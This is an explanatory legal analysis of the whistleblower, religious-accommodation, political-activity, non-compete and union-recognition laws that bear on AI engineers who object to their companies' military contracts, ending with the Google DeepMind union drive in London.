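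A worker with a classified concern can contact an inspector general, say only that the matter is classified, and ask for a secure way to report it. She can also go to a company official who has the right clearance and the responsibility to investigate, or to the intelligence committees. Even if she uses these channels, she could lose her security clearance, and with it her job. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the decision to grant or revoke a clearance belongs to the executive branch, and courts have since been reluctant to review such decisions.

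A more basic problem is that most AI engineers do not know how the military uses their model. Someone without a clearance may work on it for years without seeing a prompt or an output from the classified network. These laws all require some evidence, or at least a reasonable belief, and a suspicion based on press reports will rarely be enough.

### Four objections to one project

An engineer in California might work for a company that supplies the Pentagon with a model that identifies vehicles in drone footage. She might discover that the company told the Pentagon the model was right 97% of the time, when it was right 81% of the time in the company's own tests on similar footage.

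Whistleblower law handles this case best. Knowingly making a material false statement to the federal government is a crime, and a false figure given to win or keep a contract is related to that contract. Section 4701 and California law both protect her if she takes the test results to the inspector general, the Pentagon's contract manager or her company's compliance office. If the company has claimed payment based on the figure, the False Claims Act may also help her. She does not have to prove fraud. Even if the company has an honest explanation, such as a different set of test images, she keeps her protection as long as her suspicion was reasonable.

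She may also refuse to sign a report that repeats the false figure. Under California's refusal clause, she would have to show that signing would have broken the law, which should be possible if she knew the figure was wrong. But the clause would not protect her if she refused to work on the model at all, since making it more accurate is legal.

Her protection is less certain if the figure was honest but the Pentagon uses the model in a way the contract forbids. Suppose the contract rules out selecting targets without human review, and she learns that a military unit has switched the review off. Breaking a contract does not in itself violate a law, rule or regulation. Her best argument under Section 4701 is that an official has abused their authority, which the statute defines as using it in an "arbitrary and capricious" way that is inconsistent with the department's mission or with successful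 performance of the contract. A deliberate decision to ignore an agreed safeguard might meet that definition, but a disagreement over what "human review" means probably would not.

California's law would not help a worker whose only complaint is a breach of contract, and neither would the proposed federal right to refuse, because a contract term is not a regulation. Her position would be stronger if a binding federal rule contained the same safeguard. The company itself could enforce the contract, but it may not want to quarrel with a customer.

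If the military's use of a model breaks the law of war, a worker has a serious violation to report, though it may be hard to connect to her employer's contract. The federal War Crimes Act makes it a crime to intentionally kill people who are taking no part in the fighting, but it exempts deaths incidental to a lawful attack, so civilian deaths alone do not show that a strike was a crime. If she has evidence that a unit used the model to pick out people it knew to be civilians, she could report a violation of law related to the contract. The company might answer that the crime concerned the conduct of a military operation and was unrelated to the contract.

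In 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to give contractors specific guidance on reporting gross violations of human rights when their contracts support forces deployed abroad. The provision, a note in the U.S. Code, creates no separate remedy for a worker whose company fires her for reporting. Her evidence would also very likely be classified, so she would need a secure channel and could not lawfully take it to a United Nations investigator or a newspaper.

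Refusing to continue would be harder to defend than reporting. An order to fix a software bug does not require her to commit a war crime, even if she believes the military will commit one with the repaired software. She would be much closer to being ordered to commit one if she were told to remove hospitals from the list of places the model must never mark as targets and knew that a unit meant to attack them, because she might then be helping to commit the crime. The contractor bill would protect her only in situations like the second, and only if a court accepted that the order would have made her break a law related to the contract.

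Finally, the model may work as promised, and the Pentagon may use it within the contract and the law, while she still believes that nobody should build it. None of these statutes protects her if she refuses the work for that reason. Calling the project a danger to public safety would not help unless she could point to a specific problem with it, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity. She would need another source of protection, such as joint action under the NLRA or a law on religious belief.

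Her opposition to the project would not disqualify her from protection if she later found and reported a real violation, because these laws generally protect reasonable reports regardless of what the person reporting thinks of the contract. A pacifist who reports false invoices has the same protection as a colleague who supports the war. The company could still assign her to the project after she made the report.

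## Religious, moral and political protection for individuals

An engineer who has nothing illegal to report may still object on religious, moral or political grounds, and she can bring some of these claims on her own. The First Amendment does not protect her from a private company, because it restricts only the government. *Free Speech Unmuted* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2025) explains that a private employer does not violate it by firing someone for backing a candidate. Selling software to the Pentagon does not make a company part of the government. The First Amendment would apply if Pentagon officials made the company fire her for her opinions, but she would have to prove that they did.

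An individual worker therefore has to rely on other laws for protection. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers religion nationwide, and about half the states restrict retaliation by private employers for at least some kinds of speech or political activity.

### Which moral beliefs count as religious

Title VII requires employers with at least 15 employees to accommodate workers' religious beliefs unless this would cause "undue hardship". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, defines religion to include "moral or ethical beliefs as to what is right and wrong" if the employee holds them sincerely and with the strength of traditional religious views. J. J. Keller's *Religious nature of a practice or belief* reprints this rule. The EEOC took the standard from two Supreme Court cases about conscientious objectors to the military draft, *Seeger* (1965) and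 *Welsh* (1970).

An atheist who believes that all killing is wrong can qualify for protection, and so can a Christian whose church supports the armed forces. Jackson Lewis notes that, under the EEOC's guidance, the test is the employee's own belief, even if most people of her faith would not object.

A strongly held belief does not necessarily qualify as religious. In its 2008 manual, the EEOC excluded social, political and economic philosophies from its definition of religion, and said that religion typically concerns "ultimate ideas" about "life, purpose, and death". The current edition, *Section 12* (2021), states that it does not have the force of law, so a court could draw the line elsewhere.

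Many objectors at AI companies would have trouble showing that their objection is religious rather than political or technical. "I may not help to kill people" sounds like a religious belief in the EEOC's sense, but "This contract has too few safeguards" or "I don't trust this administration with the model" sounds like a political or technical judgement. An objection to one war is harder to classify. Draft law exempted only people who opposed all war, but Title VII has no such condition, so a Catholic engineer who applies her church's teaching on just war to a single conflict may still have a religious claim.

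### The man who would not make tank turrets

The Supreme Court has considered a worker's religious refusal to make weapons. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at the Blaw-Knox foundry in Indiana. About a year after he started, the company closed his department and moved him to one that made tank turrets. He checked the openings on the bulletin board and found that all the other departments made weapons too. He asked the company to lay him off and quit when it refused. Indiana then denied him unemployment benefits.

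The state's supreme court upheld the denial by three votes to two, calling his objection more a "personal philosophical choice" than a religious one. He had struggled to explain his belief. He was willing to make steel that might end up in a weapon, and a friend of the same faith had told him that work on turrets was not "unscriptural".

In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981, reproduced on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that judges may ask only whether Thomas left because he honestly believed his religion forbade the work. They may not decide whether he or another Jehovah's Witness understood their faith correctly.

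Thomas won unemployment benefits from Indiana, but he did not get his job back, a transfer or any money from Blaw-Knox. His claim rested on the First Amendment, which bound the state but not the foundry. An engineer who resigns over a Pentagon contract could use the case to claim benefits only if her objection is religious, because the Court limited this protection to beliefs "rooted in religion". Those benefits would replace only a small part of an AI salary.

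Wachspress cites the ruling to support her proposal that unions bargain for a right to opt out of weapons work. The Court took an objection to such work seriously but did not address what an employer owes the objector.

The more useful part of *Thomas* for an AI engineer may be that the Court accepted the line he drew between making steel and making tank turrets. She might similarly be willing to improve a general-purpose model that the Pentagon also uses, but not to adapt it for a classified network. Her employer may find this inconsistent, but that alone would not show that her belief is insincere.

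### Moving an engineer to other work

For decades, many courts let employers refuse any religious accommodation that cost them more than a trivial amount. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who would not work on Sundays. To refuse an accommodation, an employer must now show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of" its particular business, according to Mayer Brown's *US Supreme Court Decision Alert* (2023).

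The lower court had ruled against Groff because his absence burdened his colleagues, disrupted the workflow and lowered morale. Under the new test, a burden on colleagues counts only if it affects the conduct of the business. Seyfarth's *Supreme Court Rules on Undue Hardship in Religious Accommodation* explains that making them work overtime is not enough by itself. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Ruling* notes that the Court left the lower courts to decide which facts would meet the test.

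A company with thousands of engineers would probably find it hard to justify refusing one of them a transfer, because neither finding her another project nor training a replacement is a large expense for a business of that size. It would have a better defence if she were one of three people with the necessary security clearance and her departure would delay a delivery by six months. A start-up of 20 people that sells only to the Pentagon might have no other work to give her, as at Blaw-Knox.

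The breadth of her objection also matters. If she refuses only to adapt the model for military customers, the company can assign her almost any other work. If she refuses to improve any model that the Pentagon might use, a company that sells one general-purpose model to everybody may have no engineering job left for her. The broader objection may be just as sincere, but it is much harder to accommodate.

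A worker who objects to military work on religious grounds should tell her employer that the objection is religious and ask for a transfer before she refuses any work. The company can choose among accommodations that remove the conflict, so it may move her to a duller project than the one she wanted.

If the employer refuses, the worker files a charge with the EEOC and can later sue even if the agency does not take up her case. The District Court, N.D. California recorded that the former Google employees in *Anderson* followed this route and received notices of their right to sue from the EEOC. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency's priorities under the Trump administration include accommodating religious beliefs. That may encourage religious objectors in general, but nobody knows how eagerly the agency would support one who objects to the same administration's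 military contracts.

### Political activity in California

California has protected employees' political activity since 1915. Section 1101 of its Labor Code (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Labor Code § 1101*) bars employers from adopting or enforcing policies that stop employees from taking part in politics or control their political activities. Section 1102 bars employers from threatening employees with dismissal to make them follow or abandon a political line.

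California's supreme court interprets "political activity" broadly. In *Gay Law Students* (1979), the court said the term included promoting a cause and trying to persuade others to support it, and applied it to the campaign for gay rights. A campaign against military AI would easily fit this definition. Legal Aid at Work's *Your Right as an Employee to Engage in Political Activity* advises that the law generally protects a protest away from work, but that it is less clear how the law applies inside the workplace.

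The employer must also have had a political motive. In *Let's talk politics*, Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks (2024) describe a radio host who tweeted "ALL LIVES MATTER" days after George Floyd's death. His employer fired him and announced that his comments did not reflect its values. In 2023 a federal judge let his claim proceed because he alleged that the company had fired him for political views it disagreed with. An AI company that bans all mass emails about politics is legally safer than one that bans only those against the Pentagon.

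Employees may also have to prove that their employer had a "policy". A federal court in California held in 2010 that one retaliatory firing does not establish a policy, according to Volokh's *Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity*, a 2012 survey of such laws. A Louisiana court interpreting similar words reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that other employees learn what the policy is when one person is fired for political activity.

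Neither section gives an engineer the right to refuse work. If her employer fires her for not doing an assignment, and also fires colleagues who neglect other assignments, it has a nonpolitical reason for firing her.

### When the target is the employer

Courts have not clearly settled whether these sections protect a protest against the employer's own contracts. The closest case that Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks describe is *Nava v. Safeway* (2013). An employee of the supermarket chain tore down a Gay Pride poster the company had put up, told managers that he objected to its political agenda, and lost his job. An appeals court let him sue. However, the decision is unpublished, so other California courts may not treat it as precedent, and it concerned the company's message rather than its business.

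A federal court in California sided with the employer in *Smedley* (1993), suggesting that the law does not protect political activities "patently in conflict with the employer's interests". Volokh thinks the court misread an earlier case, and he found no California state court that had adopted the exception. The labour-law scholar Catherine Fisk told KQED that Google could argue that an employee may say drones are bad or call for a ceasefire, but may not accuse Google of immoral conduct while on its payroll.

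Volokh also cites a 1984 California decision suggesting that the sections may not cover a campaign to improve conditions at the employee's own workplace. A petition demanding "End the contract" is political, so it has a stronger claim to protection under Section 1101 than one demanding "Let us opt out," which concerns the employees' own working conditions. Under the NLRA, the political demand is weak and the opt-out demand is stronger.

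An engineer fired after speaking at a Saturday rally against her company's Pentagon contract has a reasonable claim under the wording of Section 1101, which contains no exception for causes that embarrass the employer. The company would reply that it fired her for disloyalty, and a jury might have to decide the real reason.

### Other states

Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in Washington State, whose laws protect electoral activities and signing certain petitions, such as those for a referendum. Seattle's ordinance goes further by barring discrimination over political ideology, including related conduct that does not interfere with job performance. Amazon's Seattle offices come under that ordinance, but Microsoft's campus is outside the city, in Redmond.

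New York protects off-duty "recreational activities" as well as partisan politics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Laws Protecting Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity Against Employer Retaliation* describes two rulings on what counts as recreation. One court allowed a claim that apparently concerned a vigil for a murdered gay student, but another held that picketing is not recreation because people picket to protest. An engineer's protection could therefore depend on whether she attended a vigil or joined a picket.

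Colorado protects workers' lawful activity outside working hours and away from the employer's premises, with exceptions for job requirements and conflicts of interest. In *Marsh v. Delta Air Lines* (1997), a federal court held that an employee had breached a duty of loyalty by complaining in a letter to a newspaper about the airline's treatment of staff and poor customer service. The court said that a public complaint about safety would not breach that duty. A Colorado engineer would therefore do better to write that a targeting model is dangerous than that her company has betrayed its principles.

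Connecticut comes closest to applying the First Amendment to private companies. Its statute protects employees who exercise First Amendment rights, provided that they do not seriously interfere with their work or their working relationship with the employer. In 2010 a court there applied it to a home-nursing worker who had reported poor care at one of her employer's customers, even though the report may have damaged the employer's relationship with that customer. The ruling is unusually helpful to an employee who wants to criticise the Pentagon as a customer. Speech that is part of the employee's job gets narrower protection. The statute also covers free-speech rights under the state constitution, and in *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015) Connecticut's supreme court held that these can protect such speech if it concerns serious wrongdoing or a threat to health and safety. A safety researcher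 whose job includes writing memos about military use might therefore have a claim over a memo that reports a dangerous fault, but probably not over one that only disagrees with company policy.

Volokh's survey does not include Texas or Virginia among its states. Volokh doubts that such laws are wise. He argues that employers may have a legitimate interest in not associating with people whose views they despise, and that they hire employees to advance the business, not undermine it.

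### Public policy and professional ethics

An employee can also sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. This claim covers dismissals for refusing illegal orders, as in the California case *Tameny*, and for other reasons. In California the policy must be well established, benefit the public at large and appear in a statute or constitution. Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks report that employees use this claim more often than they sue directly under Sections 1101 and 1102. Courts can award punitive damages and damages for distress, which the NLRB cannot, but the claim may not cover punishments short of dismissal.

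An engineer might instead rely on her profession's code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, tells its members in its code to avoid harm. In California, that code is not enough by itself to protect her, because a private association wrote it and the legislature did not enact it.

Courts elsewhere have been more receptive. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor in New Jersey objected to developing a medicine containing saccharin for children and others, because she feared saccharin was harmful. The state's supreme court accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy, but she still lost. The Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid research on a drug that needed government approval before human testing, and the court feared chaos if each researcher could decide by conscience whether a project continued.

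An accountant did better in Colorado, where the supreme court treated the state accountancy board's ethics rules as a source of public policy in *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996). But the state licenses accountants and a public body adopts their rules, whereas AI researchers need no licence. "Avoid harm" is also much vaguer than a rule against misleading accounts, so a researcher would face the same objection as the doctor in New Jersey, that the code does not clearly forbid the work.

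In 2021 Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, three of the engineers whom Google fired in 2019, sued the company in a California court, as WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto* reports. They argued that "don't be evil", a line in Google's code of conduct, was a contractual duty, and that they had been following it when they organised against work for the border agency. They dropped the suit as part of their settlement with Google, according to The Verge Today, so no court decided whether the motto was binding.

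### Thirty objectors on one project

Suppose 30 of the 40 engineers on a classified project ask to leave it on religious grounds. Each engineer needs a religious belief of their own, and the company may question whether it is sincere. If all 30 send the same letter, it will look more like a campaign than an expression of individual religious beliefs, especially if the letter is mostly about contract safeguards.

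Cost is a bigger obstacle. A company that could easily replace one engineer might have to halt the project if it lost 30, and a court could well call that a substantial cost under *Groff*. The company might therefore have to accommodate the first few objectors but not the rest. The number of objectors also mattered in *Thomas*. Indiana argued that paying benefits to people who quit for personal reasons could lead to widespread unemployment, and the Court answered that nothing in the record suggested many workers faced Thomas's choice. Religious accommodation therefore works best for a few isolated objectors and is poorly suited to a campaign that needs as many people as possible to stop a contract.

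The state laws on political activity have no comparable limit, so thirty engineers who attend a Saturday rally have the same protection as one. The company can still assign all of them to the military project on Monday.

Title VII can also protect a group that supports a religious objector. If a Quaker engineer's colleagues reasonably believe that the company's refusal to transfer her is religious discrimination, the company may not retaliate against them for opposing it by reasonable means, whatever their own religion. The *Anderson* plaintiffs rely on the same part of the law. A petition by the colleagues for her transfer would also concern a term of employment, so the NLRA should cover it. The colleagues would still have to do the military work themselves while they campaigned.

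## Leaving: non-competes and promises of silence

An engineer who cannot get off a military project can still resign, and limits on non-competes let her join or found a rival AI company straight away. They do not protect an engineer who stays and declines the work. California's ban, for instance, does not change the duties that employees owe while they are employed, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. A California company can fire her for refusing an assignment, though it cannot then stop her from working for a competitor.

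### California's ban

With a few exceptions, California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. An amendment that took effect in 2024 requires courts to void a non-compete in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored". It also extends the ban to contracts that the restrained person never signed, which would include a promise between two AI companies not to hire each other's engineers. The main exception is for people who sell a business, so a founder who sells a start-up to a larger laboratory may still have to promise not to compete with it.

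A non-compete clause can frighten workers even when it is void. In *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), the California Legislature found that employers in the state were still making staff sign non-competes that its courts would not enforce. *Business and Professions Code § 16600.1* makes it unlawful even to include one in an employment contract. It also required employers to tell current staff, and anyone they had employed after 1 January 2022, by 14 February 2024 that existing clauses were void. Under Senate Bill 699, a worker can sue for damages and a court order, and recover her legal fees if she wins.

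The same bill covers clauses signed in other states. An engineer who signed a non-compete in Redmond and then takes a job in San Francisco can ask a California court to disregard it. But her old employer might sue first in Washington State, and a court there could apply Washington law.

### Other states with many AI workers

Most states enforce a non-compete if it covers a reasonable time and area, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). British courts also enforce reasonable ones. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) lists only four other states that have enacted bans like California's: Minnesota, North Dakota, Oklahoma and, most recently, Washington.

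New York, Massachusetts and Texas are not on that list. New York's governor vetoed a ban in 2023. Massachusetts limits most non-competes to a year and does not let employers enforce them against people they lay off or fire without cause. If a company there fired an engineer for refusing military work and tried to enforce her non-compete, they would dispute whether her refusal counted as cause.

Washington's change matters most for this subject because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. For now the state bans non-competes only for employees who earn less than $126,858.83 a year, and most AI engineers earn more. The figure comes from National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026).

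The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) will void all non-competes from 30 June 2027, whatever the worker's salary and whenever they signed. The act also treats as a non-compete any term that makes a worker forfeit pay or benefits for taking a lawful job, so a company will not be able to cancel shares only for people who join a rival. The old rules still govern any lawsuit that starts before that date, so an engineer who resigns from Microsoft this winter has less protection than one who waits until July.

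An experiment with freelance recruiters suggests that non-competes keep people from changing firms. Two finance firms made about 14,000 contract offers, all with a confidentiality agreement but only some with a non-compete. *Removing noncompetes increased recruiters’ mobility and earnings* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that recruiters without the non-compete were 36% to 52% more likely to move between the two firms and earned 12% to 17% more from them. These were short freelance contracts, so the percentages are weak evidence about salaried AI researchers. Rivals that badly want a particular researcher may also pay to fight the clause or wait for it to expire.

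### The national ban that never took effect

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to replace the state rules with one national ban on non-competes. It adopted the ban in April 2024, arguing that non-competes keep wages low and suppress new ideas (Teachout, 2025, *Federal Noncompete Rule Is Dead But FTC Continues Enforcement*). The ban was supposed to start on 4 September, but a federal court in Texas blocked it nationwide on 20 August. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the courts found that the FTC had exceeded its statutory authority and that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency had not justified it properly.

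The Biden administration's appeals were still pending when President Trump took office. According to the FTC's timeline, the government asked for a pause in March 2025, the commissioners voted 3–1 in September to drop the appeals, and the agency deleted the rule on 12 February 2026.

The FTC now challenges non-competes one company at a time. In April 2026 it ordered Rollins, a pest-control group, to stop enforcing them against more than 18,000 employees, and sent warning letters to 13 other firms in the industry. An earlier order released nearly 1,800 workers at a pet-cremation business from their non-competes. In the Rollins complaint, the FTC emphasised that many of the employees earned relatively low wages and could not negotiate. A researcher who has a lawyer and several job offers would make a much less sympathetic case, and none of the agency's listed actions concerns an AI company.

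### The labour board's prosecutors change sides

For a time, workers also had a possible argument under the NLRA. In *Non-Compete Agreements that Violate the National Labor Relations Act*, Abruzzo (2023) argued as the Board's General Counsel that most non-competes were illegal because they discourage joint action. Employees who cannot work elsewhere have more to fear from being fired, and their threats to leave together are not credible.

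Abruzzo based part of her reasoning on established Board precedent. In *Morgan Corp.* (2022), the Board protected an employee who complained about a co-worker's raise and said that he and two others were threatening to quit over it. In an earlier case, it protected someone who asked a competitor about jobs on behalf of colleagues. But Abruzzo conceded that Board law did not clearly protect employees who actually quit. In 1953, the Board had ruled against six employees who resigned in a joint letter after their employer refused them a raise, because nothing suggested that they meant the letter to enforce their demand.

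The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Board never adopted her theory in a precedential decision. Her successor withdrew the memorandum in February 2025, and the Division of Advice rejected her conclusion in an advice memorandum released on 26 June 2026. The 2026 memorandum concerned two employees of Biotricity, a medical-technology company, who had signed six-month non-competes and then joined a competitor. Biotricity sued them, and they filed charges with the Board. Seyfarth's *Cementing Directional Shift* (2026) quotes the Division's statement that, in the General Counsel's view, non-competes "do not as a general matter impact employees' rights" under Section 7.

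The lawyers also found no sign that Biotricity had sued in retaliation for protected activity. Honigman's *NLRB Signals a More Employer-Favorable Approach to Noncompete Agreements* infers that enforcing a non-compete in retaliation could still break the Act. If a company ignored ten engineers who left for better pay and sued only the two who had organised a petition for an opt-out, those two would have a better case than the Biotricity employees had.

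The memorandum does not change state law, so an engineer in California is as free to leave as before. It mainly affects people in states such as Texas, who can no longer hope that a federal prosecutor will argue on their behalf.

### What still binds someone who leaves

Even in California, a departing engineer may take her skills but not her employer's trade secrets, such as unpublished training methods or the model itself. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies have been suing more often over such secrets, partly because other intellectual-property law protects AI technology poorly. Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026) similarly warns Ontario employers that hiring from a rival is still risky despite the province's ban on non-competes.

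Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge may not bar someone from a new job merely because of what she knows. The company needs evidence that she has taken or will misuse a secret. An engineer who copies files about a Pentagon project on her last day, perhaps to show a journalist, gives the company that evidence.

Confidentiality agreements usually cover much more than trade secrets. Biotricity's agreement covered all information "not generally known to the public", and the Board's lawyers accepted it because its examples showed that it was aimed at competitors. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* describes another memorandum, from March 2026, in which the Board's lawyers concluded that an employee lost the Act's protection by posting a link to a password-protected internal meeting where colleagues had discussed sensitive business information. A departing worker takes less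 legal risk by explaining why she objects to an announced contract than by revealing its unpublished terms. The whistleblower laws allow some confidential reports to officials despite these agreements, but not a general account in the press.

Non-disparagement clauses restrict opinions as well as secrets. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the Board held that broad promises of silence in severance agreements can violate the NLRA, even where there is no union. It unanimously applied that rule again in April 2026, against the retailer Prime Communications (NLRB, 2026), but two of the three members who took part said they would be open to reconsidering the rule. Benesch's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (2026) tells employers to prepare for possible changes to the law on severance agreements.

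Even the current rule generally does not help supervisors, and prosecutors may ignore a clause that nobody has enforced. The Biotricity lawyers called parts of that company's non-disparagement clause "arguably unlawful" but took no action because Biotricity had not used it against the two employees. An unenforced clause can still keep a former engineer quiet if she fears a lawsuit.

California separately voids exit terms that stop people from discussing unlawful acts at work, but this doesn't cover discussion of a lawful Pentagon contract. An engineer who resigns can often avoid such terms by declining to sign anything new, since she usually has no severance pay to lose. She should first check whether she accepted a similar clause when she was hired.

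### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement's existence. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, left without signing. He said the shares he expected to give up made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

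Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within days the company dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual.

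The dispute was about safety and candour, not weapons, but the same agreement would have silenced someone who left over a military contract. By 2026, Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori could both leave Google DeepMind and publicly object to its work for the Pentagon.

The law has also changed since then. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) forbids terms that impose a "penalty, fee, or cost" on a worker because the job ends, though it applies only to contracts made from 1 January 2026. A worker who leaves could argue that confiscating her vested shares is such a penalty. The company would answer that the act does not mention shares, and that she lost them for refusing to sign, not for leaving. Courts would have to decide whether the ban applies.

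### What resigning can cost

Most AI companies pay engineers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Someone who leaves early normally loses the unvested shares, even where non-competes are void. California's supreme court accepted one such arrangement in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), reasoning that an employee who resigns before the shares vest has not yet earned them. Washington's new act probably does little to change this, because it targets forfeiture for taking another job, and ordinary vesting stops for everyone who leaves.

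Suppose an engineer in California receives shares worth $2.4 million, vesting evenly over four years, and a $200,000 signing bonus that she must partly repay if she leaves within two years. She resigns after 18 months because her team has been assigned to a classified network. She keeps $900,000 of the shares and gives up $1.5 million. A quarter of the bonus period remains, so she also repays $50,000. If the shares have doubled in value since the grant, she gives up $3 million in unvested shares.

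Assembly Bill 692 allows the bonus term only if it is in a separate agreement, the repayment shrinks over time and carries no interest, and the company offered to pay the bonus at the end of the two years instead. If the company fires her for refusing the assignment, it can reclaim the money only if her refusal counts as misconduct.

Waiting six months would leave her $350,000 better off, because another $300,000 of shares would vest and she would owe nothing on the bonus. An objector therefore has a strong incentive to stay on the project a little longer, and the next batch of shares renews that incentive when the six months end.

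Her net loss depends on where she goes. If a rival grants her $1.5 million in new shares over the same 30 months, they roughly make up for the old ones, provided they hold their value. A university or a charity almost certainly can't match that. Someone the company fires illegally can claim back pay, but she can do so only if she shows that it unlawfully forced her out.

### Threatening to leave together

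A company can usually absorb one resignation. It has more reason to negotiate if a whole team threatens to go to a rival, because it would lose people who know its systems to a competitor. If 12 engineers each have $1.5 million in unvested shares, they would give up $18 million by leaving, so managers may reasonably doubt that they mean it. A rival's written offer to replace the shares would remove much of that doubt.

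OpenAI's staff made the best-known threat to leave together in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, and Altman was back within days. The signers included senior executives, and the largest investor also wanted Altman back. Engineers who oppose a military contract could not count on the same advantages, because they are usually a minority and their executives support the contract.

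As with a petition, the group has a stronger legal claim if it demands an opt-out rather than an end to the military contract. Recruiting colleagues after leaving can also be risky. Washington State will continue to allow contracts that forbid it, and the Board's lawyers approved such a term in 2025 in a case about BAYADA Home Health Care. California courts have been much less willing to enforce such terms. The group is safer making its demand before anyone resigns.

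The threat to leave for a rival is weaker if the rival has taken the same contracts, as several of Google's rivals, including OpenAI, did in 2026. Google engineers who threaten to move to OpenAI over military work would give up their shares and find the same customer there. Anthropic refused to authorise autonomous warfare, so it might suit people who object to that use in particular. It would suit people who oppose all military work less well, and it could not hire everyone who wanted to leave.

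Engineers would still have some bargaining power over an opt-out. If OpenAI promised new recruits that they would never have to work on classified systems, Google's objectors would have a reason to move there, even though both companies supplied the Pentagon. Google could match the promise and keep its contract, so it would give up much less than most petitions have asked for.

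## British law and the Google DeepMind union drive

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London. The NLRA does not cover staff there, but once they have worked for a qualifying period, British law requires their employer to have a fair reason to dismiss them. Most of their American colleagues lack this protection. Britain also has its own procedure for making an employer bargain with a union, and DeepMind staff are using it in a dispute largely about military contracts.

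### From a dropped pledge to a formal application

The drive began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which takes its account from WIRED. Unions were already organising at Google's British offices for other reasons. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* mentions the mass layoffs of 2023, reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures.

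On 5 May 2026, about a week after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked management to recognise them as the representatives of DeepMind's London staff. The CWU's members at DeepMind had backed the request by 98%. The unions had not polled the rest of the staff (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), so the figure does not show how much support they had across the office.

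The staff behind the request want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. A DeepMind employee writing in ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine* adds a more conventional aim, assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

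Google turned down the request on 19 May but offered to talk through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Muvija M's *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. The Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer and predicted a ballot within months (*Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026).

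The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to its human-resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who did not.

On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that rules on union recognition. According to Bot Mutiny, the application covers roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the figure at 1,200. On 1 December she said the vote had not yet taken place.

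### How a union wins recognition

The CAC appoints a panel of three to each case: its chair or a deputy, someone who has represented employers and someone who has represented workers. The panel first decides whether to accept the application and which jobs belong in the "bargaining unit", the group the union would negotiate for. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10% of the proposed unit must already belong to the union. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers lower that figure to as little as 2%, but 10% applies until they make new regulations, according to Osborne Clarke.

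The same Act made two larger changes on 6 April 2026, a month before the DeepMind request. Unions no longer have to show in advance that most of the unit would probably support them, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. They also now need only a majority of the votes cast, whereas previously the votes in favour also had to come from at least 40% of everyone in the unit.

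In a unit of 1,000, the unions therefore need 100 members to get their application accepted. If only 300 people vote, 151 votes can win the ballot, whereas the old rule required 400, so low turnout alone can no longer defeat the unions. According to Steinhorn, the organisers still hope that more than half the office will vote. They have good reason to, since management could easily dismiss the demands of a union that only 151 people had chosen.

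If more than half the bargaining unit already belongs to the union, the CAC can grant recognition without a ballot. The DeepMind organisers have told colleagues to expect a ballot, so the union probably has fewer members than that. Thompsons' *Trade union rights* explains that staff hired after the CAC receives the application do not count towards the unit and cannot vote, so Google cannot reduce the union's share of support by hiring more staff.

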